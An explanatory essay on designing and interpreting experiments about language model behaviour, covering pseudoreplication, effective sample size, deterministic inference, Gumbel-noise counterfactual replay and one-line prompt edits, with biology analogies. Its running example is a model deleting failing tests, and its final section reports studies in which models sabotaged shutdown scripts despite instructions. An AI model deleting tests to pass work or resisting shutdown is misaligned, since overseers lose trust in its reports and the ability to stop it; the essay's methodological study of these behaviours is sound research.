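Suppose the researcher honestly reports all thousand runs, and the model deleted failing tests in 11% of them. Because every run was of the same repair, 11% is the model's rate on that repair, and she can't conclude that it deletes failing tests in 11% of repairs in general.

Ecologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, imagined biologists who want to know whether maple leaves rot faster in a lake at a depth of one metre or ten. They put eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth, and after a month they find a statistically significant difference. The two spots do differ, but two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. To learn about depth, the biologists have to spread the bags over several spots at each depth, because the experimental units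 are the spots, and the bags only measure how fast leaves rot there.

Pseudoreplication means counting repeated measurements of one unit as if they were independent units. Hurlbert reviewed 176 published experiments and found it in 27% of them, or 48% of those that used statistical tests. The eight bags are still good evidence about the two spots, and pseudoreplication occurs only when someone uses them to test a claim about the whole lake. Hurlbert later reminded critics that some experiments with unreplicated treatments still allow valid tests.

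A thousand runs of one prompt are good evidence of how one model responds to that prompt. *From Prompts to Constructs* warns psychologists against treating the runs as a thousand participants. The runs may well be independent samples of what the model would say, but they all come from the same weights and training, so they don't differ from one another as people do.

With several prompts, a researcher can work out how much her repeated runs are worth. If she uses k prompts and runs each one m times, then for estimating an average over prompts of that kind

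effective sample size = km / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here r is the share of the total variation that lies between prompts rather than between runs of the same prompt. It is 0 if every prompt has the same deletion rate, and 1 if the model always does the same thing on a given prompt. If the model deleted the test 77% of the time on half the prompts and 23% of the time on the rest, r would be about 0.3.

A researcher who runs 20 prompts 100 times each has 2,000 runs. If the correlation between runs of the same prompt is r = 0.3, she has to divide that total by 30.7, which leaves the equivalent of about 65 independent observations. With an average deletion rate of 50%, treating all 2,000 runs as independent would give a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, when the true margin is about 12.

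| Prompts | Runs of each | Total runs | Effective sample size (r = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 45 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 65 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 67 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 541 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

With 20 prompts she can never get past 67, however many times she runs them, and five runs of each take her most of the way. If she has money for 2,000 runs and wants an average over many kinds of repair, she should spend it on more repairs. Long series of reruns are useful for finding rare behaviours or for measuring precisely what the model does in one important situation.

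Medical researchers use the same correction when they recruit patients clinic by clinic. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* notes that if all the patients at a clinic were identical, measuring more than one would add no information. Language models sometimes come close to this. The newer version of GPT-3 nearly always gave the same number for a given wording of a request, so its r was close to 1 and a hundred runs gave little more information than one.

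### What the error bars cover

*evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results, cites work showing that standard errors can more than triple once they account for repeated runs of the same question. In its reanalysis of a public ranking of models, a third of the gaps between neighbours were not statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

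The simplest remedy is to average the runs of each question and then calculate the margin of error from those averages, so that each question counts once however often the model answers it. *GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values that models express, recommends this and cites Hurlbert in support. A reworded question isn't necessarily a new one either. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups every question with its paraphrases and all the replies to them. In one set of tests, 195 labelled prompts formed 75 groups, and in another, 670 formed 52.

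Researchers can also easily make too few runs. If a researcher runs two prompts once each and gets different replies, the difference may come from the wording or from the random draws. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) argues that many studies of prompting have this flaw and may therefore overestimate the effect of the prompt. The study runs each prompt repeatedly on several models, then splits the variation into what is due to the prompt, what is due to the model and what remains when both stay the same.

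The wording matters, often in unexpected ways. *AllSummedUp* (2025), which surveys earlier work, reports that an extra space, a line break or a different format for the same request can change a model's output drastically. A researcher may therefore measure the deletion rate for her saved text to within two points, then find a very different rate after adding a blank line. She could not have discovered this by rerunning the original text.

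An error bar is hard to interpret unless the reader knows what varied. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) includes a checklist item for researchers to name the sources of variation that their error bars capture. An error bar calculated from a thousand reruns captures variation from the random sampling of tokens. It does not capture variation from the choice of prompt or from the training that produced the model.

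### Identical mice in three laboratories

Biologists can't copy an animal, but they have bred strains of mice whose members are genetically almost identical. Crabbe, Wahlsten and Dudek (1999), in *Genetics of Mouse Behavior*, used such mice to test how much a result depends on the laboratory. They tested the same strains in Albany, Edmonton and Portland, starting between 8:30 and 9:00 local time on the same April morning. All three laboratories used the same kinds of apparatus, food and bedding, changed the cages on the same days and gave the mice six tests in the same order.

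The mouse strains differed strongly, as expected, and some differences hardly varied between laboratories. In all three cities, one strain drank alcohol eagerly and another avoided it. But the laboratory also affected most of the behaviours. Mice in Edmonton were more active on average than those elsewhere. Mice without a working gene for one serotonin receptor moved around a raised maze more than normal mice did in Portland, about as much in Edmonton and, if anything, less in Albany. Each laboratory, working alone, could have published a different conclusion about what the gene does.

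Crabbe and colleagues could not identify the cause. The experimenter in Edmonton was badly allergic to mice and wore a respirator for every test, which nobody had thought to standardise. Experimenters can affect results. *Genes, Environments, and Mouse Behavior* (Crabbe, 2004) describes an analysis of records on 8,034 mice whose tails had been dipped in hot water. The best predictor of how quickly a mouse pulled its tail out was the person doing the test, just ahead of the mouse's genes.

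The animal welfare scientist Hanno Würbel has argued that standardising experiments more strictly makes their results harder to reproduce. When all the animals in an experiment live under the same conditions, they behave more alike, so small differences between groups stand out. But those differences may exist only under those conditions, in which case another laboratory, with its own noises and smells, will fail to find them. Würbel called the belief that strict standardisation makes results reproducible the "standardization fallacy".

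In 2009 Würbel, his student Helene Richter and Joseph Garner tested the idea on data from an earlier study in several laboratories. They regrouped the mice in the data so that some comparisons used animals from uniform conditions and others used a deliberate mixture. Ignoring the differences in conditions produced about ten times as many spurious results, according to BioEd Online. Critics objected that regrouping old data proved little and that laboratories might find it impractical to vary their conditions.

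A direct test gave a weaker result. Richter, Garner and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior*, had six laboratories each compare two strains twice, once using mice of the same age with the same things in their cages, and once varying both factors. Variation tended to make the laboratories' results agree more, but not nearly enough to offset the other differences between them, such as lighting and whether the experimenters wore gloves. The wider evidence is mixed. *Testing the reproducibility of ecological studies on insect behavior* found effects specific to individual laboratories despite shared protocols, but it also cites a study of drugs in mice in which shared protocols made the laboratories' results much more similar.

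Rerunning a saved text is about as strict as standardisation can get. A second team with the same weights, text and settings will find nearly the same deletion rate, apart from chance, but this agreement doesn't show whether the rate holds for any other repair. When Crabbe and colleagues got different results in different laboratories, they had reason to suspect that some detail that varied between the laboratories, such as one experimenter's respirator, had affected the results. Two teams that share a prompt won't get that warning, because they also share the prompt's incidental details.

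So the researcher should vary her prompts on purpose, for example by changing the programming language, the fault, the user's tone and the developer's instructions, and see whether the deletions persist. The six-laboratory study suggests varying the factors that differ in real use, since changing two convenient ones may not be enough. Twenty rewordings by the same person may all describe the same sort of repair. For the same reason, Kwon and Zou's random split of their 36 openings was a better check than more outputs from each opening would have been.

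### Clones and training seeds

Even with varied prompts, the reruns all come from one model, so they can't show whether its habits are unique to it or shared by any model with the same training. Biologists have studied a similar question in the Amazon molly, an all-female fish species whose daughters are clones. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, put newborn sisters into separate compartments of identical bare tanks and fed them alike. Seven weeks later, they released each of 31 fish into an open tank four times and measured how far it swam in five minutes.

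Some fish consistently swam further than others. Differences between individuals made up about 30% of the variation in distance, and this share didn't change noticeably when other clones grew up together for one week or four. The fish may still have met slightly different smells or scraps of food, so we can't be sure their surroundings were identical. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2026) reported in *Author Correction* that they had matched body sizes to the wrong fish in the original analysis, but the main results held when they repeated it with the right ones.

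That 30% is the same quantity as r, with fish in place of prompts. Four swims by each of 31 fish make 124 measurements, which by the formula are equivalent to about 65 independent ones. For estimating an average, they are as informative as the 2,000 runs on 20 prompts.

A thousand runs of one model are more like a thousand swims by one fish that forgets each swim than like single swims by a thousand clones. Copies of a weights file are identical, and no run affects the next. A better counterpart of clonal sisters is a group of models that developers train with the same recipe and data but different training seeds. The training seed determines the weights' random starting values and often the order in which the model sees its training text. It is separate from the seed that fixes the choice of tokens in a run.

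Studies of such sister models disagree about how much they differ, partly because they measured different things. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to an existing family of small models, using nine new seeds at each of five sizes. Training mostly went similarly across seeds, though a few runs were clear outliers. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) gave three sister models a large set of grammar tests. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best and worst scores were usually only 0.02 apart, but in a tenth of the conditions the gap was above 0.16.

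*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports much larger differences. It compared models with 1.3 billion weights across eight seeds. Their scores on standard tests varied greatly, and still varied substantially when every model saw the same text in the same order and only the starting values differed. Grammar may be more stable because a model practices it on nearly every sentence in the training text. Skills a model has only half learned are more likely to depend on chance.

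Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, trained models from different random seeds and compared their next-token probabilities over the course of training. The models quickly became more alike, then moved apart. The larger ones slowly came together again, but the smallest never did. The models agreed more on common words and on grammatical words such as "of" than on rarer words that carry more meaning. Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, photographed 26 clonal mollies every three seconds during the day for ten weeks. The fish already behaved differently on their first day of life. Unlike the models, they then grew steadily less alike, and their early differences still predicted their behaviour at the end of the ten weeks.

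The results for larger models are encouraging, but today's leading models are far bigger than any of these and go through much more training after learning to predict text. Models that agree about the next word may still respond differently to a failing test. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that models with the same training can fail on different prompts meant to get round their safeguards. Outsiders usually can't check whether this is true of a leading model, because the developer releases the product of a single long and expensive training run.

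Studying a single language model can be enough for some purposes, because millions of people may use it. If that model deletes tests, its users have a problem whether or not another model trained the same way would do the same. A primatologist who follows a single chimpanzee, by contrast, usually hopes to learn something about chimpanzees in general, and readers would care much less about a habit unique to that animal. A researcher studying language models needs more training runs to claim that a training method causes the deletions, and models from several developers to claim that language models in general delete tests.

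Such comparisons quickly run short of subjects. For questions about models in general, *GYROval* counts each model as one unit, however many answers it gave. With only 11 to 20 models, a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 8% to 12% of the time. Rankings are especially fragile. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) ranked eight model versions by how consistently they answered, then examined that ranking just as critically. It concludes that in tests with a few dozen prompts and a handful of models, readers mostly remember the order, which is the part the data support least.

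## What do fixed seeds and exact replay add?

The thousand reruns drew fresh random numbers, so they can't reproduce any particular run. The researcher needs some control over the random draws to check the record of Tuesday's run, or to find out whether it would have ended differently without the deadline sentence.

### Three kinds of replay

People use "replay" for three operations. One is resampling, which reuses the saved text but not the random draws.

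In an exact replay, she also reuses the old random draws, and the model writes the same text, token for token. She needs the weights, the settings, the seed and arithmetic that comes out the same to the last digit. The replay adds no information about what the model did, because the transcript already records that. But it lets someone else confirm that the transcript is genuine, and it shows that the equipment is steady enough for her to change one thing and attribute any difference in the text to that change.

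She can also feed the recorded text back through the same weights. The program then recomputes the activations and scores at every position without randomly picking any new words, so she needs no seed. She can do this years later with only the transcript and the weights.

The recomputed numbers are usually very close to the originals but rarely identical. Qin, Du and colleagues (*Vosti*, 2026) had a model write a reply, fed the same text back in, and compared the two sets of scores at 384 positions. They used vLLM and SGLang, two free programs for running language models. With the standard settings and a Llama model, the scores matched to the last bit at 53 positions in vLLM and 59 in SGLang. With a Gemma model, they matched at only 5 in each program. These mismatches hardly matter for a rough picture of what the model was computing, but they can matter a great deal where two tokens had nearly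 equal scores.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers at temperature zero

The same prompt can give different answers even with the temperature set to zero, so that setting doesn't guarantee exact replay. It removes the random draws by making the program always pick the token with the highest score.

Part of the reason is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, a machine that keeps three digits can get two different totals for 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then does the same with the second 0.4 and ends with 100. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, then adds 100 and rounds 100.8 to 101.

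*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, argued that the order in which parallel sums finish is not the main reason identical runs of a language model give different results. Many engineers had thought it was, because graphics chips do thousands of sums in parallel and, they assumed, add the results in the order they finish. But if you repeat the same large multiplication on one of these chips a thousand times, you get exactly the same result every time. The operations that depend on which core finishes first are hardly ever used when a language model produces text.

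The number of other people using the server changes between runs. A server processes many requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how it divides up the work. When there are many requests, each core of the chip can do a whole sum by itself. When there are few, some cores would sit idle, so the program splits one long sum among several cores and then adds the partial results. That changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. The server would give the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests, but no user can see or control other people's requests.

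He tested this by giving a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After that, the contexts differed, and so did the text that followed.

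Rounding can only reverse a choice when the two scores are almost equal, so the model must have given the two continuations nearly the same probability. The split of 992 to 8 reflects how busy the server was, and treating the thousand answers as ordinary samples would wrongly suggest that the model favours "Queens" by more than a hundred to one. To estimate the model's own probabilities, a researcher has to sample at a temperature above zero or read the scores directly.

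The fix is to make the program add numbers in the same order however many requests it is handling, a property called batch invariance. For the step in which the model draws on earlier text, for example, He's version cuts the text into pieces of a fixed size, while the usual program sets the size to keep every core busy. With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the program ran more slowly. A smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short replies with vLLM's standard settings, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

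### How far deterministic serving has spread

Less than two weeks later, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang that was 34% slower on average. In one test, the same request was run 50 times, mixed with other requests in various ways. Normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, and the new mode produced one. The new mode also let users attach a seed to each request to repeat runs at temperatures above zero. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a similar mode, still in beta, that works on chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel and has been tested on dozens of models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built batch invariance into how it trains and runs its own model, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports very little loss of speed.

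Companies that serve many customers at once have had less reason to adopt deterministic modes. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when a single request in a batch required determinism, the whole batch had to use the slower method and throughput fell by 56%. It suggested that this may be why people mostly kept these modes for debugging and verification. The slowdown is shrinking. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cut the delay per token to between 1.04 and 1.17 times normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in modes of vLLM and SGLang. It also found that with SGLang's standard settings, which are not deterministic, changing only the load on the server changed the model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

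Software labelled "deterministic" can still give different results when the same computation is done in different ways. Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang by varying the batch, cutting the prompt into different pieces, feeding replies back in and reusing stored work from earlier requests. Three of the four set-ups passed every test with the Llama model, but all four failed in every category with the Gemma model. Qin and colleagues then built a system that matched in all 5,488 comparisons, and they proved that it should, given certain assumptions about the hardware and compiler. That guarantee doesn't cover a change of chip or software version. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) likewise obtained identical reruns only after fixing the type of chip, the software, the number format and the way the work was divided among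 chips. A researcher who wants to replay a run in five years should therefore record all of these along with the seed.

Users of the big commercial services can do much less. OpenAI describes its seed setting as a best effort and warns that it changes its systems a few times a year. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, tells customers that answers vary fairly often even when the seed and the reported system version match. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complains that the company has deprecated the setting in one interface and left it out of a newer one. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 returns an error if a user sets a temperature other than the default, according to a notice quoted in TMS Software's *Add support to Claude sonnet-5 model*.

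### Separating the scores from the luck

With the seed and a deterministic program, the researcher can repeat Tuesday's run. To say what would have happened without the deadline sentence, she must also decide what it means to keep the randomness the same while the probabilities change. The usual answer relies on the Gumbel-max trick, which splits the choice of a token into a part that comes from the model and a part that is pure chance.

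The program first computes a score for every token, as usual. It then draws a separate random number u between 0 and 1 for each token and converts it into noise with the formula

g = −ln(−ln u)

This noise follows the Gumbel distribution. About nine values in ten lie between −1.1 and 3.0. The program adds each token's noise to its score and picks the token with the highest total. At a temperature of 1, this gives every token exactly the probability it would have had under the ordinary method. (At other temperatures, the program divides the scores by the temperature first.)

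Take three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Draws of about 0.40, 0.80 and 0.48 give noise of 0.1, 1.5 and 0.3.

| Token | Score | Noise | Total | Total if an edit raises the first score to 2.2 | Total if an edit raises it to 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Second | 1 | 1.5 | **2.5** | **2.5** | 2.5 |
| Third | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The second token is chosen, although the model gave the first a higher score. Suppose an edit to the prompt raises the first token's score and leaves the others unchanged. If the score rises to 2.5, the first token is chosen with the same noise. If it rises only to 2.2, the second is still chosen, even though the edit has made it less likely. So for this particular draw, an edit that raised the score to 2.2 would not have changed the output, but one that raised it to 2.5 would have.

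LMSYS uses this trick for the seeds in SGLang's deterministic mode, where a formula computes the noise from the seed. If the noise depends only on the seed and the position in the text, keeping the seed and editing the prompt automatically produces this kind of counterfactual.

### Recovering the noise behind a text

Most transcripts don't include a seed, but Ravfogel and colleagues showed how to infer noise that could have produced a given text, as long as the researcher has the model's weights and the context.

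Suppose the scores were 2, 1 and 0 and the text contains the second token. That token must have had the highest total. The method first draws a plausible value for that total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by ln(e² + e¹ + e⁰), or about 2.41. If it draws 2.5, it then draws totals for the other two tokens from Gumbel distributions shifted by their own scores and cut off at 2.5, so that the second token's total remains the highest. If these are 2.1 and 0.3, subtracting the scores leaves noise of 0.1, 1.5 and 0.3 for the three tokens, the same as in the table. The program repeats this at every position, then changes the prompt or the model and generates the text again with the inferred noise.

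Another pass over the same token might give totals of 1.2, 4.0 and 0.9. The noise would then be −0.8, 3.0 and 0.9, and raising the first score to 2.5 would not change the outcome. The method produces noise that fits the text, but the researcher cannot tell whether it is the noise the computer actually drew, so they should repeat the method many times and report how often the deletion goes away.

Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to check whether supposedly narrow changes to a model are narrow, testing GPT2-XL and a version of Llama 3. They used MEMIT, which edits a model's weights to change one fact, to make a model place the Louvre in Rome and, in a separate edit, koalas in New Zealand. They shifted the activations with two kinds of steering, one to make the model more truthful and the other to change the gender of the people it wrote about. They also compared the base Llama with the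 version its developer had trained to follow instructions.

For each change, they gave the original model the first five words of 500 random Wikipedia sentences and let it write up to 25 more tokens. They inferred the noise behind each continuation and reused it with the altered model. The sentences had nothing to do with the Louvre or koalas, so a change that affected only its target would have left nearly all of them unchanged. MEMIT came closest, but its sentences still differed from the originals by about 10% to 15%, measured by the number of edits needed to turn one into the other. The other changes altered the sentences more. Under the instruction-trained Llama, an Egyptian weightlifter became a squash player. A man whom the original model had called a director of the US Securities and Exchange Commission became a politician, though he was in fact an academic.

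They then looked at sentences that the Louvre edit was supposed to change. When they replayed the noise, 54.6% of the 75 sentences that had placed the Louvre in Paris placed it in Rome, and the rest still placed it in Paris. Other details changed too. In one sentence, the museum's location changed from Paris to Rome, its founding year from 1308 to 1108, and its founder from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian.

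This is good evidence that the edits had side effects, but the edit distance probably exaggerates how many there were. A pope is a sensible founder for a museum in medieval Rome, so that change may follow from the new city. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that small differences in the choice of tokens build up quickly, so a single altered word near the start could make a sentence look thoroughly rewritten. The noise is also tied to position, so if the altered model inserts one extra word, the noise that belonged to the tenth word now acts on a different one.

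*Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) later put recovered noise to practical use. The researchers wanted to show students an improved version of their own essay, because they thought a sample answer by somebody else would be hard to learn from. They treated each essay as if a language model had written it, inferred the noise, then replayed it with a prompt specifying a different score. An adjustable setting controlled how strongly the noise pulled the new text towards the original. For essays by university students learning English, the new versions were closer to both the originals and the intended scores than those from three other methods. For summaries by schoolchildren, one competing method stayed closer to the originals but was much worse at reaching the intended scores.

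Students wrote those essays, so the noise doesn't describe the thinking that produced them. It is useful for keeping a rewrite similar to the original, which is how McNichols and colleagues present it. The same caution applies to a text of unknown origin, because the method will find suitable noise whether a person, another model or the same model under a different prompt wrote it.

### Same probabilities, different counterfactuals

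A deeper difficulty is that two programs can give every token the same probability, before and after every possible edit, and still differ in what Tuesday's run would have been with a given edit. Ravfogel and colleagues apply this known result about causal models in general to language models.

Suppose a run picked the second of the three tokens, and an edit then raises the first token's score from 2 to 2.2. The probabilities change from 67%, 24% and 9% to 71%, 21% and 8%. A program can pick tokens with Gumbel noise or with the ordinary single draw between 0 and 1. The single draw requires choosing the order in which the tokens divide up the range.

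| How the program picks, with the luck held fixed | Still picks the second token | Switches to the first | Switches to the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel noise | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| One number, tokens in the order 1, 2, 3 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| One number, tokens in the order 1, 3, 2 | 87% | 0% | 13% |

With fresh draws, all three programs would pick the second token 21% of the time after the edit, and no amount of resampling could tell them apart. But they give different results for what this particular run would have done. Strangely, when the tokens are in the order 1, 3, 2, an edit that favours only the first token switches some runs to the third, even though the third has become less likely.

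The Gumbel method can't do that. It satisfies a condition called counterfactual stability, which roughly means that a run switches to a new outcome only if the edit raised that outcome's probability by a larger factor than the old one's. Ravfogel and colleagues also appeal to a model of human choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. In this model, people add random noise to the value of each option and choose the highest. They prove that if a program works this way, with independent noise from the same distribution for each of three or more tokens, then only Gumbel noise gives the usual probabilities. Chatzi and colleagues compared the two methods by changing details in prompts, such as the name of a story's hero. Ravfogel and colleagues report that the Gumbel method gave counterfactuals closer to the original text.

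These are good reasons to choose the Gumbel method when designing a new system, or when nobody knows how the old one picked its tokens. But they don't show that it gives the right counterfactual for Tuesday's run. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that other methods also satisfy the stability condition, and staying close to the original is convenient but doesn't prove a method correct. If the company's program drew one random number for each token it generated, the counterfactual for that run depends on that program and the order in which it lists candidate tokens. The company could replace the method without changing the probability of any reply, so users wouldn't notice.

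So the researcher should say which method she assumed. The choice matters when someone wants to know whether the deadline sentence caused Tuesday's loss of work. A developer who just wants fewer deletions can use the rates from ordinary reruns, which are the same under every method.

### Replaying evolution from the freezer

Biologists can't rerun the history of life, but they have argued for decades about whether it would turn out the same way. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined restarting it from some distant point and thought it would turn out very differently. Simon Conway Morris, who had studied some of the same fossils, disagreed, because unrelated animals have often evolved similar features, such as the eyes of octopuses and vertebrates.

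The philosopher John Beatty later noticed that Gould had conflated the idea that history might turn out differently from an identical starting point with the idea that a small early change would alter what came later. A researcher can test the first idea on a language model by resampling and the second by editing the text.

Richard Lenski came closer than anyone to a real replay. In 1988 he started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a common ancestor. Every day his team moved a hundredth of each population into fresh broth, and every 500 generations they froze a sample that they could later revive. The broth contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't feed on when oxygen is present. It took more than 30,000 generations for one of the populations to evolve the ability.

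Either the bacteria had needed one extraordinarily rare mutation to feed on citrate, or earlier mutations in that population had made the ability easier to evolve. In 2008 Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski reported reviving bacteria from different points in the population's history and letting them evolve again. No citrate feeders appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later samples evolved the ability significantly more often. They concluded that, by generation 20,000, some mutation had made the ability easier to evolve.

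In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich questioned whether history was so important. They selected directly for citrate feeding, and their bacteria evolved it within about 100 generations. They concluded that the long wait in Lenski's flasks was an artefact of the experimental conditions. The two results are compatible, because earlier mutations may well have mattered under Lenski's daily routine while bacteria under stronger pressure evolved the ability by a quicker route. A replay therefore shows what depends on history only under the conditions of that replay.

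Blount and colleagues did what would be called resampling from a series of saved points in a language model. The revived bacteria underwent new mutations each time, and nobody could make the old ones happen again in the same cells at the same moments. Biology has no equivalent of the seed, so a biologist can estimate how likely citrate feeding was to evolve from generation 20,000, but can't replay the original population with every mutation the same but in slightly warmer broth.

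### What a fixed seed is good for

A seed's most practical use is to make comparisons more precise. Suppose the researcher runs the original text with 100 seeds and gets 11 deletions, then runs it without the deadline sentence and gets 4. If the two sets used unrelated random draws, a standard test would estimate that chance alone produces a difference at least this large about 6% of the time, which just misses the usual threshold for significance.

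Now suppose she used the same 100 seeds for both texts and compared the runs in pairs. If all 4 remaining deletions come from seeds that also produced a deletion before, 7 seeds changed from deletion to no deletion and none changed the other way. Seven changes in the same direction would happen by chance only about 1.6% of the time, so pairing gives her much stronger evidence from the same number of runs.

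But she can't count on such neat pairs. If 9 seeds had changed one way and 2 the other, the totals would still be 11 and 4, but the chance figure would be back to between 6% and 7%. Pairs work best when the edit leaves most of the text alone. In a long task, the two runs soon contain different words, and the shared noise then does little to keep them alike. The server can also make runs differ, so before she trusts any pairs, she should run the unedited text twice with the same seed. If those two runs differ, an edited pair may also differ for reasons unrelated to the edit.

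A fixed seed also makes a demonstration easy to check, which people can mistake for a sign that the behaviour is typical. With 11 deletions in 100 seeds, she could publish one of the 11, and anyone with the same weights and equipment would see the model delete the test every time they replayed it. A thousand replays would still be a sample of one run, standardised even more narrowly than identical mice in identical cages. They would have to change the seed to learn how often the model deletes the test, and change the repair to learn whether it does so in other repairs.

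## What does changing one line of a prompt or transcript show?

The researcher tests whether the deadline sentence affects the deletions by copying the text up to some point and changing only that sentence in the copy. They then run many continuations of both versions and compare how often deletions occur.

Suppose she runs each version 1,000 times, and the model deletes the test in 110 runs with the sentence and 40 without it. The difference between the two rates is her estimate of the sentence's effect, and its 95% margin of error is

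1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of runs. That gives 7 percentage points, give or take 2.3. (Pairing the runs by seed can narrow that margin.)

She also has to choose how much of the old run to keep. Suppose the user mentioned the deadline at the start, and the model then opened three files and wrote two messages before it deleted the test. If she removes the sentence about the deadline but keeps everything after it, she learns only how the sentence affects the last step, and the model's old messages may refer to a deadline that is no longer in the transcript. If she removes the sentence and reruns everything after it, she measures its whole effect, including any change in which files the model opens. The two results can differ a lot, so she should state where her reruns began.

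Aditya and Gerson, in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, used the method on the model Kimi K2.5. They asked it to improve a company's email to investors, and among the company's files it found a legal review showing that the main client used the product to watch an ethnic minority. The model disclosed the problem in the email in 65% of runs. When they replaced the troubling part of the review with something mundane, it never disclosed the problem. They then restored the review and varied only who would receive the email. The disclosure rate was 88% for the company's board, 23% for a regulator and 11% for the company's landlords. The model's behaviour must therefore also depend on who will read the email, because a general objection to surveillance would not produce such a spread.

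### The shutdown dispute

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave language models simple maths problems. Each model had to type a command to get each new problem. After a few problems, it received a warning that the next request would shut down the machine. It could make the request anyway and leave the task unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown script and carry on.

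In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown. Some did so in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to. The strength, clarity and position of the instruction all affected how often models obeyed it. Oddly, they obeyed it less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than in the user's message.

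In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that the models were trying to follow two conflicting instructions. They built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each of five versions.

| Version | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| The user explains beforehand that a shutdown message may come and that the model must comply | 84% |
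| The user adds that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| As above, but the model also learns that a newer model will replace it after a complete wipe | 100% |
| Unclarified instructions, with the shutdown coming only after the maths is finished | 100% |

These figures use a strict definition of compliance. In the first four versions, Gemini was scored as complying only if it asked for the next problem straight away, so a run where it looked through some files first counted as a failure. Many of the failures in the first version were attempts to hand in the answers early or save them. But in the second version, some runs included attempts to rename the shutdown script or remove permission to run it.

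The clarified instructions also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each. A participant in a one-week project organised by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, later repeated part of this with Palisade's code. o4-mini sabotaged the shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's prompt, somewhat below the 23.4% Palisade had reported, and in none of 100 with prompts modelled on Google DeepMind's. A hundred runs without sabotage can't rule out a rate of 3%, but they show that the drop wasn't limited to Google DeepMind's version of the test.

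Palisade had meanwhile tried clearer instructions, which reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own test, it again worked less well. Palisade's researchers replied that Google DeepMind's exact instruction hadn't eliminated resistance in every model they tried either. In February 2026, Palisade described a similar test with a robot, in which explicit instructions to allow shutdown again reduced resistance in simulated trials but did not eliminate it.

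### Wording and motive

The experiments leave little doubt that the wording affects whether Gemini resists in this test. It is less clear which words matter, because the successful edit both gave shutdown priority and told the model to keep asking for the next problem. The team had noticed that Gemini sometimes stopped issuing commands because it took that to be the way to accept a shutdown, which counted as a failure under the strict definition. So some of the rise from 84% to 100% may come from telling the model how to comply. Separating the two effects would require testing the prompt with neither addition, with each one alone, and with both.

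Even an edit that changed only one thing wouldn't show why Gemini resisted shutdown. If a dog drops a stolen sausage when its owner shouts, the owner still doesn't know whether the dog took it out of hunger or in play. Gemini may have had no tendency to avoid shutdown and simply received two conflicting orders. It may have had a mild tendency that a clear order overrides. Or it may have resisted only because it couldn't finish its set of problems if the machine was shut down. All three explanations predict that a clear enough order will end the resistance.

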